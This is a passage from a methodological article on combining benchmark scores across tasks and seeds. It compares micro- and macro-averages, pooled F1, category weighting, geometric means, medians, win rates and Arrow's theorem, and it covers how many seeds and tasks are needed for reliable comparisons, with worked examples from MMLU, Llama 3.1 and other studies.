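Task boundaries can be just as arbitrary. Suppose the publisher of task 1 had released its 8,000 items as eight files of 1,000, and a researcher treated each file as a task. If A leads by 2 points on each file, the macro-average over the eleven tasks puts A ahead by 0.27 points, although no answer has changed. The micro-average is still 84.6 to 83.8. Micro-averaging is safer when the parts are subdivisions of one test.

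Micro-averaging is also right when the items are a sample of real use. If a company tests on 10,000 randomly chosen customer requests and then sorts them into four topics, the micro-average estimates the share of future requests that the method will handle correctly. Because the number of requests per topic is also random, A's standard error rises from 0.33 to 0.36 points.

Few public benchmarks meet that condition. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) points out that the overall score on MMLU does not weight subjects by how often users encounter them. BIG-bench, a suite of 204 tasks, averages over tasks and deliberately includes many rare ones, so its score reflects performance on unusual problems more than in typical use. Neither average can be used to estimate performance in typical use without information about what users ask.

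### Macro-F1 and pooled F1

"Macro-F1" usually means the unweighted average of the F1 scores for each class within one task, not an average over tasks. A rare class therefore counts as much as a common one.

Pooling F1 across tasks is less straightforward than pooling accuracy. For one class of interest, the "positives":

F1 = 2 × correct positive predictions / (predicted positives + actual positives)

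Adding up the counts from all tasks before dividing gives the pooled F1. This equals a weighted mean of the task F1 scores, where each task's weight is its predicted positives plus its actual positives. The weights therefore depend on the model's predictions, so two models tested on the same items can have different task weights.

The consequences can be strange. Take two more invented methods, C and D, and two tasks with 100 actual positives each:

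| | Easy task: predicted, correct, F1 | Hard task: predicted, correct, F1 | Mean of the two F1 scores | Pooled F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 100, 90, 0.90 | 300, 80, 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.57 |
| D | 100, 89, 0.89 | 20, 20, 0.33 | 0.61 | 0.68 |

C has the higher F1 on both tasks, but D has the higher pooled F1. C's many predictions on the hard task raise that task's weight to 67%, while D's few predictions leave it at 38%. This reversal can't happen with accuracy, because every model answers the same number of items. Pooled F1 still makes sense if all the predictions belong to one stream of decisions, such as flagging suspicious payments, but it doesn't summarize performance on separate tasks.

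"Micro-F1" also has a variant whose weights don't depend on the system's output. *Macro-Average* (Gowda, Lignos and colleagues, 2021) treats each distinct word in a translation as a class. Its micro-average weights each word's F1 score by the word's count in the human translation plus a small constant. Its macro-average gives rare words the same weight as "the" and "and".

The choice of average mattered in a comparison of two French-to-English systems, one trained on translated sentence pairs and one trained without them. Their BLEU scores were almost equal (31.1 and 31.2), but the first system led by 2.2 points on the micro-average and by 8.0 on the macro-average, so it must have been much better on less frequent words. Those words carry much of a sentence's meaning. In tests that used translations to search for documents across languages, the macro-average was the best indicator of search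 quality in five of six settings. It was a poor indicator of fluency, which depends more on common words.

### How MMLU and other benchmarks combine scores

MMLU has 14,042 questions across 57 subjects. The smallest subjects have 100 questions each, while professional law has 1,534, which gives it 11% of the weight in a micro-average. A macro-average over subjects gives law the same weight as every other subject, less than 2%.

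*OLMES* specifies the macro-average because it better represents the diversity of fields, but adds that the choice generally makes little difference. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the report on a family of open language models, follows the *OLMES* standard. EleutherAI's Evaluation Harness, a widely used testing program, micro-averages by default by pooling the questions.

Meta has published both averages for its Llama 3.1 models. The macro-averages below come from the model card, *Llama 3.1 8B*, and the micro-averages come from *Llama 3 Evaluation Details*. All the scores are for the base models, before Meta tuned them to follow instructions. MMLU-Pro is a harder successor to MMLU.

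| Benchmark | Average | 8B | 70B | 405B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Macro | 66.7 | 79.3 | 85.2 |
| MMLU | Micro | 65.6 | 79.0 | 85.4 |
| MMLU-Pro | Macro | 37.1 | 53.8 | 61.6 |
| MMLU-Pro | Micro | 35.6 | 52.0 | 59.6 |

On MMLU, the difference between the macro-average and the micro-average is small and changes sign, which supports the remark in *OLMES*. On MMLU-Pro, the largest Llama model's published macro-average of 61.6 would have been 59.6 as a micro-average. That difference is more than four times the item sampling error, which is roughly 0.45 points for the benchmark's approximately 12,000 questions. A rival that reported a micro-average of 60.5 would seem to be behind Llama, even though its micro-average was higher.

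The label on an average can also be wrong. For the tuned 405B model, the card reports an MMLU-Pro micro-average of 73.3, but the evaluation document reports 72.2. The card's scores for the other two tuned sizes are also higher, by 1.3 points each. These gaps are similar to those between the base models' macro- and micro-averages, so the card's scores for the tuned models are probably mislabeled macro-averages.

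Benchmarks that cover several datasets usually take a plain mean of the dataset scores. GLUE averages its task scores, after averaging the metrics within any task that has more than one. The main average in MTEB, a benchmark for text embeddings (numerical representations of texts), is also a mean over tasks. In *Statistical multi-metric evaluation and visualization of LLM system predictive performance*, Ackerman, Farchi and colleagues (2025) note that Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard ranks models by their average across datasets, and consider such averaging common but possibly too simplistic.

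### Should a tiny task get a full vote?

Equal weights give task 4 a quarter of the result, even though its score has a standard error of 3.3 points. That noise is a fair objection to macro-averages reported without error bars, but it widens the interval without biasing the comparison between A and B. Cutting task 4's weight would reduce the noise but also change what the average estimates. If the ability task 4 tests matters as much as the others, collecting more items for it is better. With 800 items instead of 200, the standard error of A's macro-average would fall from 1.0 to 0.7 points, whereas 600 extra items for task 1 would barely reduce it.

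When more items aren't available, partial pooling in a hierarchical model, also called *shrinkage*, can steady the noisy task scores without changing the weights. Longjohn and colleagues use a version in which the prior acts like imaginary answers added to the real ones:

shrunk score = (imaginary right answers + real right answers) / (all imaginary answers + all real answers)

They illustrate the method with two models and three tasks of 200, 10,000 and 20,000 questions. Both models have a true accuracy of 50% on every task, except that the second has 52.5% on the smallest, which gives it a true macro-averaged lead of 0.83 points. In the simulated results, the second model gets 115 of the 200 questions right and the first gets 100, while they tie on the other tasks. The observed lead is 2.5 points, with a bootstrap 95% interval from −1.0 to 5.9. The smallest task accounts for 97% of the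 variance. The hierarchical model gives an interval from 0.3 to 2.1, and they conclude that it correctly identifies the better model.

Shrinkage does make the estimate steadier, but this example is much weaker evidence for it than it looks, because nearly all of the second model's lead comes from the priors. The first model's prior adds about 2,000 imaginary right answers and 2,000 wrong ones, while the second's adds about 2,100 and 1,900. This puts the second model 2.5 points ahead on every task before any real answers are counted. If both models had the first model's prior, the estimated lead would drop from about 1.3 points to 0.1, with an interval from roughly −0.8 to 1.0.

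On VTAB, where the prior is much vaguer, shrinkage has almost no effect. The leading model averages 68.0% with or without it. Even the smallest VTAB task has 711 test images, enough that such a vague prior barely changes its score.

### Near-duplicate tasks count twice

The second common objection to equal weights is that including two versions of the same task gives double weight to the ability they test. In *OLMES*, ARC-Easy and ARC-Challenge contain school science questions from the same collection. Together they make up a fifth of the ten-task average, twice the share of all 57 MMLU subjects. But merging them into one task changes the published averages only slightly. Mistral-7B's lead over Llama 3 8B grows from 0.4 to 0.6 points, and the order of all 15 models in the main results stays the same.

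*BenchScope* (2026) looks for redundancy in benchmark scores. Across 4,576 models on the second version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, it estimates that the six benchmarks provide only about 1.7 independent signals. Two of them, BBH and MMLU-Pro, rank models in nearly the same order, with rank correlations between 0.88 and 0.97 in seven subgroups of models. Part of this overlap arises because stronger models tend to be better at nearly everything. Two benchmarks can therefore rank a broad range of models similarly and still test different abilities, so a high correlation alone is a poor reason to merge them.

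Weights can also account for similarity automatically. Berriaud and Wattenhofer (2025), in *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces*, propose rules under which similar tasks share weight, based on a distance between tasks that the user defines. Every task gets some weight, near-copies get almost equal weights, and adding another copy barely changes the weights of distant tasks.

The rule that a group of copies should keep exactly the weight of one original conflicts with treating near-copies equally. Suppose a suite has one isolated task and a cluster of three very similar ones, so the cluster gets half the weight. If the three are equally far apart, each gets a sixth. If two are much closer to each other than to the third, those two get an eighth each and the third gets a quarter. Tiny changes in distance can move the cluster from one arrangement to the other, so the weights jump even though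 the tasks hardly change. Berriaud and Wattenhofer relax the rule to avoid these jumps.

Their method leaves the hardest choice, the distance, to the user. They mention CoLA and SST-2 in GLUE as similar tasks. In both, a model classifies single sentences, but CoLA is about grammar and SST-2 is about sentiment. They should share a vote if the suite is meant to cover task formats, but not if it is meant to cover abilities.

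### Averaging within categories first

A simpler remedy is to group related tasks, average within each group, then average the groups equally. *GENEB* does this with its 100 genetic tasks, which fall into 13 categories. Predicting histone modifications (chemical changes to the proteins that package DNA) accounts for 30 tasks, and recognizing promoters (where the reading of a gene starts) for 22. Together, these two categories get 52% of the weight in the plain mean but 15% in the category-level mean. The histone category also contains near-duplicates, since two of its source collections cover the same ten targets.

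Averaging by category also creates an imbalance. Chromatin accessibility has a single task, which counts thirty times as much as any one histone task, and the category has no other tasks to average out that task's noise.

For the 40 models in the study, the two averages give very similar rankings, with a rank correlation of 0.988. The same five models lead under both, although two of them swap places. With 40 models and no ties, that correlation still corresponds to a typical (root-mean-square) shift of about 1.8 places. A high correlation is also easy to get when models differ this widely in quality, so it is weak evidence that the two averages agree on how to order models with similar scores.

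The choice between the plain mean and the category-level mean affects specialized models' scores the most. Scores are Matthews correlation coefficients, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect. The two means differ by 0.009 on average, but for Evo-1-131K the category-level mean is 0.298, which is 0.044 below the plain mean. Its developers trained it only on DNA from prokaryotes, such as bacteria, whereas 12 of the 13 categories concern eukaryotes, such as animals and plants. A biologist who studies bacteria would therefore learn little about the model from either mean.

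*The ML-SUPERB 2.0 Challenge* (2025) found that rankings in a speech-recognition competition could shift significantly between a macro-average over three categories and a micro-average of the raw scores.

How to group the tasks is also a judgement. In the running example, B's lead falls from 2.75 to 2.0 points if tasks 3 and 4 form one category, and to 1.2 if that category also includes task 2.

### Choosing the weights directly

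A researcher who knows how a method will be used can weight the tasks to match. Suppose a company expects 40% of its work to resemble task 1, 30% task 2, 20% task 3 and 10% task 4. With these weights, A scores 71.0 and B scores 72.6, and A's item sampling error is 0.66 points. The test sets don't need to have these proportions, because the researcher can apply the weights to the task scores afterwards.

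Weights chosen for other purposes are harder to interpret. *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* (2026) gives more weight to benchmarks that separate the best models, cover many models and have recent results. This can help rank current models, but the weights depend on which models are in the comparison, so the average doesn't estimate performance on any fixed mix of work. The system also lets one benchmark belong to several categories without adjusting for the overlap, so a benchmark such as MMLU can influence three category scores.

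Whatever weights an average uses, readers need to know how much the conclusion depends on them. *Unified Deployment-Aware Evaluation of Open Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports that changing the weights of its four tasks alters parts of its ranking, especially when truthfulness gets more weight.

Longjohn and colleagues plot this sensitivity for VTAB, which divides its tasks into natural, specialized and structured images. The plot covers every possible weighting of the three categories and colours each point by the model that would rank first, with grey where the top two are too close to separate. A model called Rotation averages 60.4%, well behind the leader's 68.0%, but it ranks first when structured images get most of the weight. The structured tasks include judging an object's orientation or distance, so Rotation could be the best choice for a robot even though it ranks sixth overall.

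For two methods and a few tasks, one number can show how the ranking depends on the task weights. If tasks 2, 3 and 4 share the remaining weight equally, A has the higher weighted average only when task 1 gets more than 68% of the weight.

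## When does a macro-average mislead even with correct error bars?

When tasks use different scales, a task with a larger scale can have more influence on the ranking, even if all tasks have equal weight. Running more seeds makes the average more precise but doesn't correct this. Suppose a researcher adds a fifth task to the running example, scored out of 1,000 instead of as a percentage, and A scores 620 and B scores 600. The macro-average becomes 172.8 for A and 171.0 for B. A now leads, although B is still ahead on three of the five tasks and A's advantage on the new one is only 2% of its scale. Dividing the new scores by ten puts B back in front by 1.8 points.

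Scales can also differ less visibly. On a task with two possible answers, useful scores lie between 50 and 100, whereas an open-ended task can use the whole range from 0 to 100. Even when two tasks have the same range, the one on which models' scores vary more has more influence on the models' ranking. Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, add that improvements are easier to make on some tasks than on others, and that the mean rewards the easier improvements more.

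### Three ways to lead by two points

Even when all tasks are scored on a common scale, the same average lead can come from very different results on individual tasks. The three invented methods below each beat the same baseline by 2 points on average over eight tasks.

| Method | Leads on the eight tasks | Mean | Median | Interquartile mean | Tasks won | Tasks to remove before the lead disappears |
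|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | 1.5 on four, 2.5 on four | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 8 | all |
| F | 17.5 on one, 0.5 on five, −2 on two | 2.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 6 | 1 |
| G | 7 on three, −1 on five | 2.0 | −1.0 | 1.0 | 3 | 3 |

With a seed standard deviation of 1 point and three runs per method on each task, the standard error from seeds is 0.29 points in all three rows, so every lead is about seven standard errors. But F leads only because of one outlying task and would trail by 0.2 points without it, and G is worse than the baseline on most tasks.

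Treating the tasks as a sample gives standard errors of 0.19 for E, 2.25 for F and 1.46 for G. The wider error bars are a useful warning, but they don't distinguish a single outlier from a method that suits a minority of tasks.

### How often do leaderboard rankings depend on a few tasks?

Oh (2026), in *Position*, argues that readers take "state of the art" to mean more than the best mean score. To see how often the extra meaning holds, Oh took the top models from ten public rankings (20 models from eight of them and 14 from the other two) and compared every pair. The model with the better mean then had to pass three tests:

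- *Win rate*: the share of tasks on which it does better. It fails at 60% or less.
- *Effect size*: its mean lead divided by the standard deviation of its leads across tasks. It fails at 0.2 or less.
- *Breakdown point*: the smallest share of tasks whose removal would erase its lead. It fails at 20% or less.

Method F, with an effect size of 0.31, would fail only the breakdown test, and method G, with an effect size of 0.48, would fail only the win-rate test. By the formula, an effect size of 0.2 means that the gap is a fifth of the variation between tasks, so the threshold is lenient. Oh incorrectly describes this gap as slightly larger than that variation.

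| Ranking | Tasks | Fail win rate | Fail effect size | Fail breakdown point | Fail at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM MMLU (exam questions) | 57 | 34% | 23% | 35% | 39% |
| LiveBench (language models) | 21 | 39% | 22% | 36% | 44% |
| Open ASR (speech recognition) | 8 | 35% | 30% | 32% | 46% |
| Open VLM (images and text) | 29 | 21% | 26% | 41% | 42% |
| VBench (video generation) | 16 | 34% | 22% | 47% | 54% |
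| TabArena, two classes (data tables) | 30 | 38% | 28% | 59% | 61% |
| TabArena, several classes | 8 | 42% | 44% | 52% | 59% |
| TabArena, regression | 13 | 47% | 3% | 55% | 58% |
| TSFM-Bench, absolute error (forecasting) | 72 | 46% | 29% | 57% | 62% |
| TSFM-Bench, squared error | 72 | 60% | 55% | 75% | 75% |

Of the 1,702 pairs, 52% failed at least one test. However, these are pairs of leaderboard entries rather than published claims, and some are nearly tied. On HELM MMLU, the failure rate was 53% among the top ten models but 20% among the top 60, where more pairs are far apart in quality.

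Adding tasks didn't lower the rate, which was 30% with seven MMLU subjects and 39% with all 57. That makes sense for win rate and effect size, because they describe how leads vary between tasks, and a larger suite only measures that variation more precisely.

Oh warns that the tests don't identify the cause of a failure. A low win rate may reflect a weak model or tasks that reward conflicting abilities, and a small effect size may reflect a negligible gain or different scales. The two TSFM-Bench rows use the same models and data, so the metric alone explains the higher failure rate for squared error. Squaring magnifies large errors, so one unusual dataset can dominate the mean.

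Averaging scores that are on different scales probably distorts at least two other rows. On Open VLM, the top two models differ by 1.92 points, which Oh reports as a 1.05% difference, so the average "accuracy" must be about 183. An average that high is possible only if some datasets have scales that go far above 100.

For TabArena's regression tasks, Oh averages the typical size of the prediction errors, measured in each dataset's own units. A dataset with values in the thousands therefore outweighs one with values below 1. If one of the 13 datasets supplied the whole difference between two models, the effect size would be 1/√13, or 0.28, however large the difference. The published effect sizes average 0.28, with a standard deviation of 0.04. Nearly every pair passes the effect-size test, probably because a single dataset determines the result. TabArena's own leaderboard uses Elo ratings,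 which depend on wins and losses, so the failures in this row reflect Oh's average more than the leaderboard.

### Rescaling and geometric means

The simplest remedy for unlike scales is to measure each score from chance level:

rescaled score = 100 × (score − chance) / (100 − chance)

If task 1 in the running example has two possible answers and the others are open-ended, rescaling increases A's lead on task 1 from 2 points to 4 and reduces B's macro-averaged lead from 2.75 to 2.25. Rescaling is therefore another way to choose task weights. Dividing each task's scores by their spread across models would equalize the tasks more fully, but it would magnify noise on tasks where the models are about equally good, and adding a model would change every score.

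Another option is to compare each model with a fixed reference. In *fev-bench*, a suite of 100 forecasting tasks, Shchur, Ansari and colleagues (2025) divide each model's error on each task by the error of a simple baseline forecast. They then combine the ratios with a *geometric mean*, the Kth root of the product of K numbers.

The arithmetic mean of error ratios depends on which model is the reference. Suppose model X has errors of 1 and 2 on two tasks and model Y has errors of 2 and 1. With X as the reference, Y's ratios are 2 and 0.5, which average 1.25, so Y looks 25% worse. With Y as the reference, X looks 25% worse. The geometric mean is 1 either way. In *fev-bench*, Shchur and colleagues use the geometric mean and clip ratios to between 0.01 and 100, so the choice of baseline can't change the ranking unless a ratio falls outside that range.

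A ranking by geometric mean can still depend on whether the researcher counts right answers or errors. In the running example, B's geometric mean accuracy is 6.8% higher than A's, and its geometric mean error rate is 2.3% lower. If A had scored 93 on task 1 instead of 91, B's geometric mean accuracy would still be 6% higher, but its geometric mean error rate would also be 4% higher.

Very low scores also have a large effect on the geometric mean, which is zero if any score is zero. In the named-entity study by Sälevä and colleagues, the standard errors of the means, medians and geometric means were mostly between 0.1 and 0.5 F1 points with the datasets held fixed. The exception was the geometric mean for individually trained XLM-R, which had a standard error of 1.19, probably because some runs scored close to zero.

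### Medians and interquartile means

Medians and interquartile means resist outliers by ignoring the size of the most extreme results. This helps if F's gain of 17.5 points comes from a faulty test set, but if F has learned to do something the baseline can't, the median lead of 0.5 hides the most important finding. Medians also need many runs, and interquartile means can drop whole tasks, as the Atari results showed.

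### Clarus-7B or gemma2-9B?

Sälevä and colleagues tested how the choice of aggregate affects the ranking of the four language models in their XQuAD study. They added random noise to each model's score in each language, matching the variation they had measured from decoding and test items, and then ranked the models by three aggregates. Across 1,000 repetitions, two models kept the same place throughout, but the order of the other two depended on the aggregate.

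| Aggregate | Clarus-7B has the higher score | gemma2-9B has the higher score |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 75.5% | 24.5% |
| Median | 64.7% | 35.3% |
| Geometric mean | 5.1% | 94.9% |

The published table is easy to misread because it gives rank 1 to the lowest F1 score. Aya-expanse, the best model in all 12 languages, always has rank 4. Gemma2 appears above Clarus in 75.5% of resamples by the arithmetic mean, so it usually had the lower mean F1. This matches the published differences, in which Clarus leads by 0.3 F1 points on average, with a standard error of about 0.5, and each model is ahead in six languages.

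The geometric mean reverses the order because it penalizes uneven scores. When the spread is moderate:

geometric mean ≈ mean − variance / (2 × mean)

Clarus's scores have a standard deviation of 8.9 points between languages, compared with 5.1 for gemma2. At a mean of 30, for example, the penalty would be 1.3 points for Clarus and 0.4 for gemma2, a difference large enough to outweigh Clarus's small lead. Someone who needs acceptable results in every language may well be better off with gemma2, but the data barely separate the two on average F1 over these languages.

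### Win rates depend on which other models are present

Ranks avoid the problem of scale because they use only the order of the models on each task. A model's average *win rate* is the share of its comparisons with other models that it wins, over all tasks. With M models and no ties, it equals (M − average rank) / (M − 1), so win rates and average ranks put the models in the same order.

Shchur and colleagues report win rates beside their error ratios and name two weaknesses of the win rates. A win by 0.1 points counts as much as a win by 20, and the rates change when new models are added. Zhang and Hardt show that adding a model can even change the order of the existing ones. Their example starts with three models on nine tasks, then adds a fourth, called N here.

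| Tasks | Order of P, Q and R | Order after N joins |
|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | P, Q, R | P, Q, N, R |
| 5–7 | Q, R, P | Q, N, R, P |
| 8–9 | R, P, Q | R, P, Q, N |

At first, P and Q have 10 wins each and R has 7. Adding N doesn't change how P, Q and R rank on any task, but Q beats N on all nine tasks and P beats it on only six. Q therefore moves ahead of P by 19 wins to 16 (the paper prints 17 instead of 16, which doesn't affect the order).

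This is an instance of a theorem about voting that the economist Kenneth Arrow published in 1950, with tasks as voters and models as candidates. If three or more models can be ranked in any way on each task, no method of combining the rankings meets all three of these conditions: a model that ranks above another on every task also ranks above it overall, no single task always determines the overall ranking, and the overall order of two models depends only on their order on each task.

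A model's win rate can also fall because a rival improves. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) points out that if a developer trains a model specifically on one dataset and it overtakes a competitor there, the competitor's win rate falls although its own score is unchanged.

### Must diverse benchmarks have unstable rankings?

Zhang and Hardt also measured stability on seven real benchmarks that average scores across tasks. Replacing some of a task's labels with random ones shrinks the gaps between models on that task but, on average, keeps their order. For each benchmark, they looked for the label noise that would change the overall ranking most. The more the tasks' rankings of the models differed, the more the overall ranking could change, with a correlation of 0.96. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, whose six tasks ranked the models very differently, the worst-case noise reversed the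 order of 54% of model pairs, compared with 11% on GLUE.

For eleven benchmarks that use win rates, they searched for the set of weaker models that would most change the order of the top 20% if included. In over half of them, at least one top model could move by half the length of the list or more. The correlation between disagreement and instability was weaker here, at 0.61.

The label noise is equivalent to reweighting the tasks, although they call such changes irrelevant. If 10% of a task's labels stay intact, every lead on that task shrinks to a tenth, as if the task had a tenth of its weight. The search could give one task a hundred times the weight of another. When at least half the labels had to stay intact, so that weights differed by at most a factor of two, the worst case on the Open LLM Leaderboard reversed the order of 13% of model pairs.

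Some of the trade-off is also unavoidable. If all tasks rank the models identically, no positive weights can change the order, so rankings can be unstable only when tasks disagree. The result is better evidence that rankings on diverse suites depend on task weights than that diverse suites are badly designed.

Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, reply that Arrow's theorem assumes any pattern of rankings can occur, whereas real rankings often have structure. One such structure is *single-peakedness*, which means the models can be arranged along a line so that each voter has a favourite and ranks models lower the further they are from it. Majority votes between pairs of models then give a consistent ranking, and adding a new model doesn't change the order of the others.

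The voters in their main study are metrics, such as accuracy and speed, rather than tasks. They tested 3,486 combinations of models and metrics on MMLU, and the rankings were single-peaked in all 57 subjects for 41% of the combinations. Single-peaked rankings escape the theorem, but a researcher can't assume them without checking. Average ranks also change easily in their examples. On the history questions, adding Llama-2, the least accurate of 16 models, moved Claude-3-Opus from third place to fifth, behind GPT-3.5. They found similar reversals in 44 of the 57 subjects.

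### The case for the plain mean

Adding models to the comparison causes none of these problems for the arithmetic mean, because each model's mean depends only on its own scores. The mean is also additive, so the difference between two models' means always equals the mean of their per-task differences, which isn't generally true of medians. Readers who have the task scores can drop a task or change its weight and calculate how much the result changes.

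Additivity also makes the standard error easy to calculate. *Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian and International Open-source LLMs* (2026) reports both average ranks and average accuracies, and calculates error bars for the average accuracies by combining the datasets' variances. Medians and geometric means usually need resampling. Ranks are harder still, since a tiny change in score can swap two nearly tied models. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) warns that standard approximations can fail at such ties, and resamples tasks to estimate how likely each model is to take each rank.

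The mean also reflects how much a method gains or loses on each task. Method G loses to the baseline on five of the eight tasks, but someone who will use it equally often on all eight gets 2 points more on average than with the baseline. Choosing by win rate would lead that person to pick the baseline, which is the worse choice for them.

Oh accepts that mean scores help people find good models and objects only to treating them as proof of broad superiority. "Highest average accuracy on these eight tasks" accurately describes each of E, F and G if a point means roughly the same on every task. The average "accuracy" of 183 on Open VLM doesn't meet that condition, so error bars can't make it meaningful.

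## How many seeds and tasks are needed, and what should be reported?

If the four tasks are a sample, B's lead of 2.75 points over A has a standard error of 1.65. Training with more seeds or adding tasks could reduce that error, and a short formula predicts how much each would help.

### More seeds or more tasks?

Suppose each method has S independent runs on each of K tasks. B's observed lead on a task is its true lead there plus the seed noise that remains in the two averages. Each average contributes the seed variance divided by S, so the noise in the lead has twice that variance. Averaging over K independent tasks divides everything by K:

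variance of the average lead = (variance of the true lead across tasks) / K + 2 × (seed variance) / (K × S)

With fixed tasks, the first term drops out.

In the running example, the variance of the true lead is 10.25 and the seed variance is 1. In the last column below, the true leads vary as before, but the seed standard deviation is 5 points instead of 1.

| Design | Runs per method | Standard error, seed standard deviation 1 | Standard error, seed standard deviation 5 |
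|---|---|---|---|
| 4 tasks, 3 seeds | 12 | 1.65 | 2.59 |
| 4 tasks, 10 seeds | 40 | 1.62 | 1.95 |
| 4 tasks, unlimited seeds | unlimited | 1.60 | 1.60 |
| 8 tasks, 3 seeds | 24 | 1.17 | 1.83 |
| 12 tasks, 1 seed | 12 | 1.01 | 2.24 |

In the original example, unlimited seeds would cut the standard error only from 1.65 to 1.60, while four more tasks would cut it to 1.17. The four extra tasks would also add degrees of freedom, lowering the multiplier for a 95% interval from 3.18 to 2.36. If B's lead stayed at 2.75, the interval would still just reach zero. For an 80% chance of a significant result, the researcher would need about 14 tasks in total.

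The first and last designs take the same number of runs. Since the second term of the formula depends only on the total number of runs, a study that aims to generalize to new tasks never loses precision by spreading its runs over more tasks. But using only one seed per task makes it impossible to separate seed noise from real differences between tasks.

Adding seeds can help more than adding tasks when seed noise is large. Unlimited seeds beat a doubling of the tasks if 2 × (seed variance) / S exceeds the variance of the true lead. With three seeds and the leads in this example, the seed standard deviation must be above 3.9 points, as it was when Dodge and colleagues fine-tuned BERT-large on small datasets. Seeds also matter more when each seed produces one model that is tested on every task. If the seed's effects on different tasks have correlation ρ, the variance of the mean lead stays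 above 2ρ × (seed variance) / S, however many tasks the suite has.

New tasks take work to prepare, too. If adding one costs as much as c training runs, the most efficient design has roughly this many seeds:

seeds per task = (seed standard deviation / standard deviation of the true lead) × √c

For c = 10, this gives one seed per task in the original example and five in the noisier version.

### What pairing does, and when a shared seed pairs nothing

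Pairing by task already lowers the standard error to 1.65 points. If A and B had run on different sets of four tasks, the differences in task difficulty would not cancel, and the standard error would be 17.3 points. Pairing by item also cancels differences in difficulty between items within a task.

Researchers can also pair scores by data split, the division of a dataset into training and test examples. Bouthillier and colleagues recommend generating, say, ten random splits, training both methods on each, and comparing scores only within a split. They overstate the benefit of pairing in their appendix, because they add the two methods' standard deviations to get the standard deviation of an unpaired difference. For independent runs the variances add, so if each method has a standard deviation of 1 point, the difference has a standard deviation of about 1.41 points, not 2.

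Giving both methods the same seed number is a much weaker form of pairing, because the seed only sets the start of a stream of random numbers. If B has an extra layer, it uses more of the stream for its initial weights, and everything drawn afterwards, including the order of the data, can differ from A's. Matching the data order requires a separate random generator for it, or reseeding before each stage.

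Even truly matching the seeds of two methods may help little, because training amplifies tiny differences. In the ResNet-50 experiment by Zhuang and colleagues, two runs of the same method with the same seed disagreed almost as often as two runs with different seeds. Runs of two different methods with matched seeds are unlikely to agree more often than that.

Pairing scores by seed does almost no harm with 30 runs, but it can with three. This limits the advice of Bouthillier and colleagues to pair when in doubt, which assumes that pairing does no harm. A paired test on three differences has two degrees of freedom, so its 95% confidence interval uses a t multiplier of 4.30. An unpaired test on the same six scores has four degrees of freedom and a multiplier of 2.78. If scores from the same seed are uncorrelated, the paired interval is typically about 55% wider.

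### How large must a gap on one task be?

Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, gives a threshold for comparing two scores on one task. Sparse autoencoders are tools for interpreting language models, which break a model's internal activity into separate features. If s is the standard deviation across seeds and each side has S seeds:

smallest reliable gap = t × s × √(2/S)

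Here t is the multiplier from Student's t distribution. Chanin scored one fixed autoencoder five times with different evaluation seeds to estimate s. Four degrees of freedom give t = 2.78, so the threshold for a difference between two single-seed scores is about 3.9 times s. One metric measures how well removing 500 features strips an unwanted association from a classifier. Its average score was 0.351 and its threshold was 0.086. The threshold for the most reliable metric in the study was 0.008.

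The paper gives a threshold of roughly 1.6s for three seeds on each side and 1.0s for five. Its own formula, with 2S − 2 degrees of freedom, gives 2.27s and 1.46s, so the printed thresholds are about 30% too low.

These thresholds also account only for evaluation noise. Chanin trained four variants of one autoencoder design with three training seeds each, and on several metrics a different variant scored best for each seed. A gap between two trained autoencoders can therefore persist when the evaluation is repeated without showing which variant is better.

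In the running example, s is 1 point and S is 3, so the threshold is 2.27 points. B's leads on tasks 2, 3 and 4 exceed it, but A's 2-point lead on task 1 does not. Pooling the seed variance over all four tasks and both methods raises the degrees of freedom to 16 and lowers the threshold to 1.73, which A's lead exceeds. However, running four tests increases the chance of a false alarm. The Bonferroni correction accounts for this by dividing the 5% level by the number of tests, which raises the threshold to 2.3, above A's lead.

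A study also needs more runs than the threshold alone implies, because it will miss a true gap exactly at the threshold about half the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of one seed standard deviation on a single task, it needs 17 runs per method.

### Why it helps to vary more than the seed

Suppose the choice of data split contributes a variance of 3 to a score and the training seed contributes 1. Ten runs with different seeds on one fixed split have a standard deviation of 1 and an apparent standard error of 0.32. But their mean has a typical error of 1.76 as an estimate of performance over all splits, because the choice of split shifts all ten scores by the same amount. If every run uses a new split and a new seed, the standard deviation doubles to 2, but the typical error of the mean falls to 0.63.

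This is why Bouthillier and colleagues advise researchers to randomize as many sources of variation as they can at once. The earlier formula for a macro-average applies here too, with k runs in place of the tasks. If v is the variance of one run's score from all sources and ρ is the correlation that the shared choices create, then:

variance of the mean = v/k + ρv(k − 1)/k

More runs shrink the first term, but the second rises towards ρv, which is 3 in the example. Their ideal procedure has no such term, because it repeats the search for training settings before every run. But it took 1,070 hours for 100 runs, compared with 21 hours when all the runs shared one search.

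They then tested how closely the procedure that needs less compute could match the ideal one. With up to 100 runs that varied only the initial weights, the mean was at best about as precise as the mean of two ideal runs. Varying only the data split made it as precise as two to ten ideal runs, depending on the task. Varying everything except the search made it as precise as two to 100 ideal runs, and took no more compute than varying the weights alone.

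Training settings can matter more than the seed. *Empirical Privacy Variance* (2025) measured how well fine-tuned GPT-2 models protected the privacy of their training data. At all four levels of privacy protection, the larger model's standard deviation across seeds was about half its standard deviation across training settings (0.28 against 0.56 at one level). For the smaller model at the strictest level, the two standard deviations were equal.

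Researchers can't fully follow this advice if they need to compare their results with published scores on an official test set, because resampling that set would invalidate the comparison. A study that follows the advice will also report a larger standard deviation, so readers may think its method is less stable unless the caption lists what varied.

### Judging by how often one method wins

Bouthillier and colleagues also propose a decision rule based on the probability that one method beats the other in a single run:

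1. Train both methods many times, in pairs that share a data split where possible.
2. Calculate the share of pairs in which the first method scores higher.
3. Resample the pairs to get a confidence interval for that share.
4. Conclude that the first method is better if the whole interval is above 0.5 and its upper end is above 0.75.

For independent, normally distributed scores with equal variance, a probability of 0.75 corresponds to a gap of 0.95 standard deviations of a single run. The rule needs 29 pairs to keep both the false positive and false negative rates at 5%. With a threshold of 0.55, it would need more than 700.

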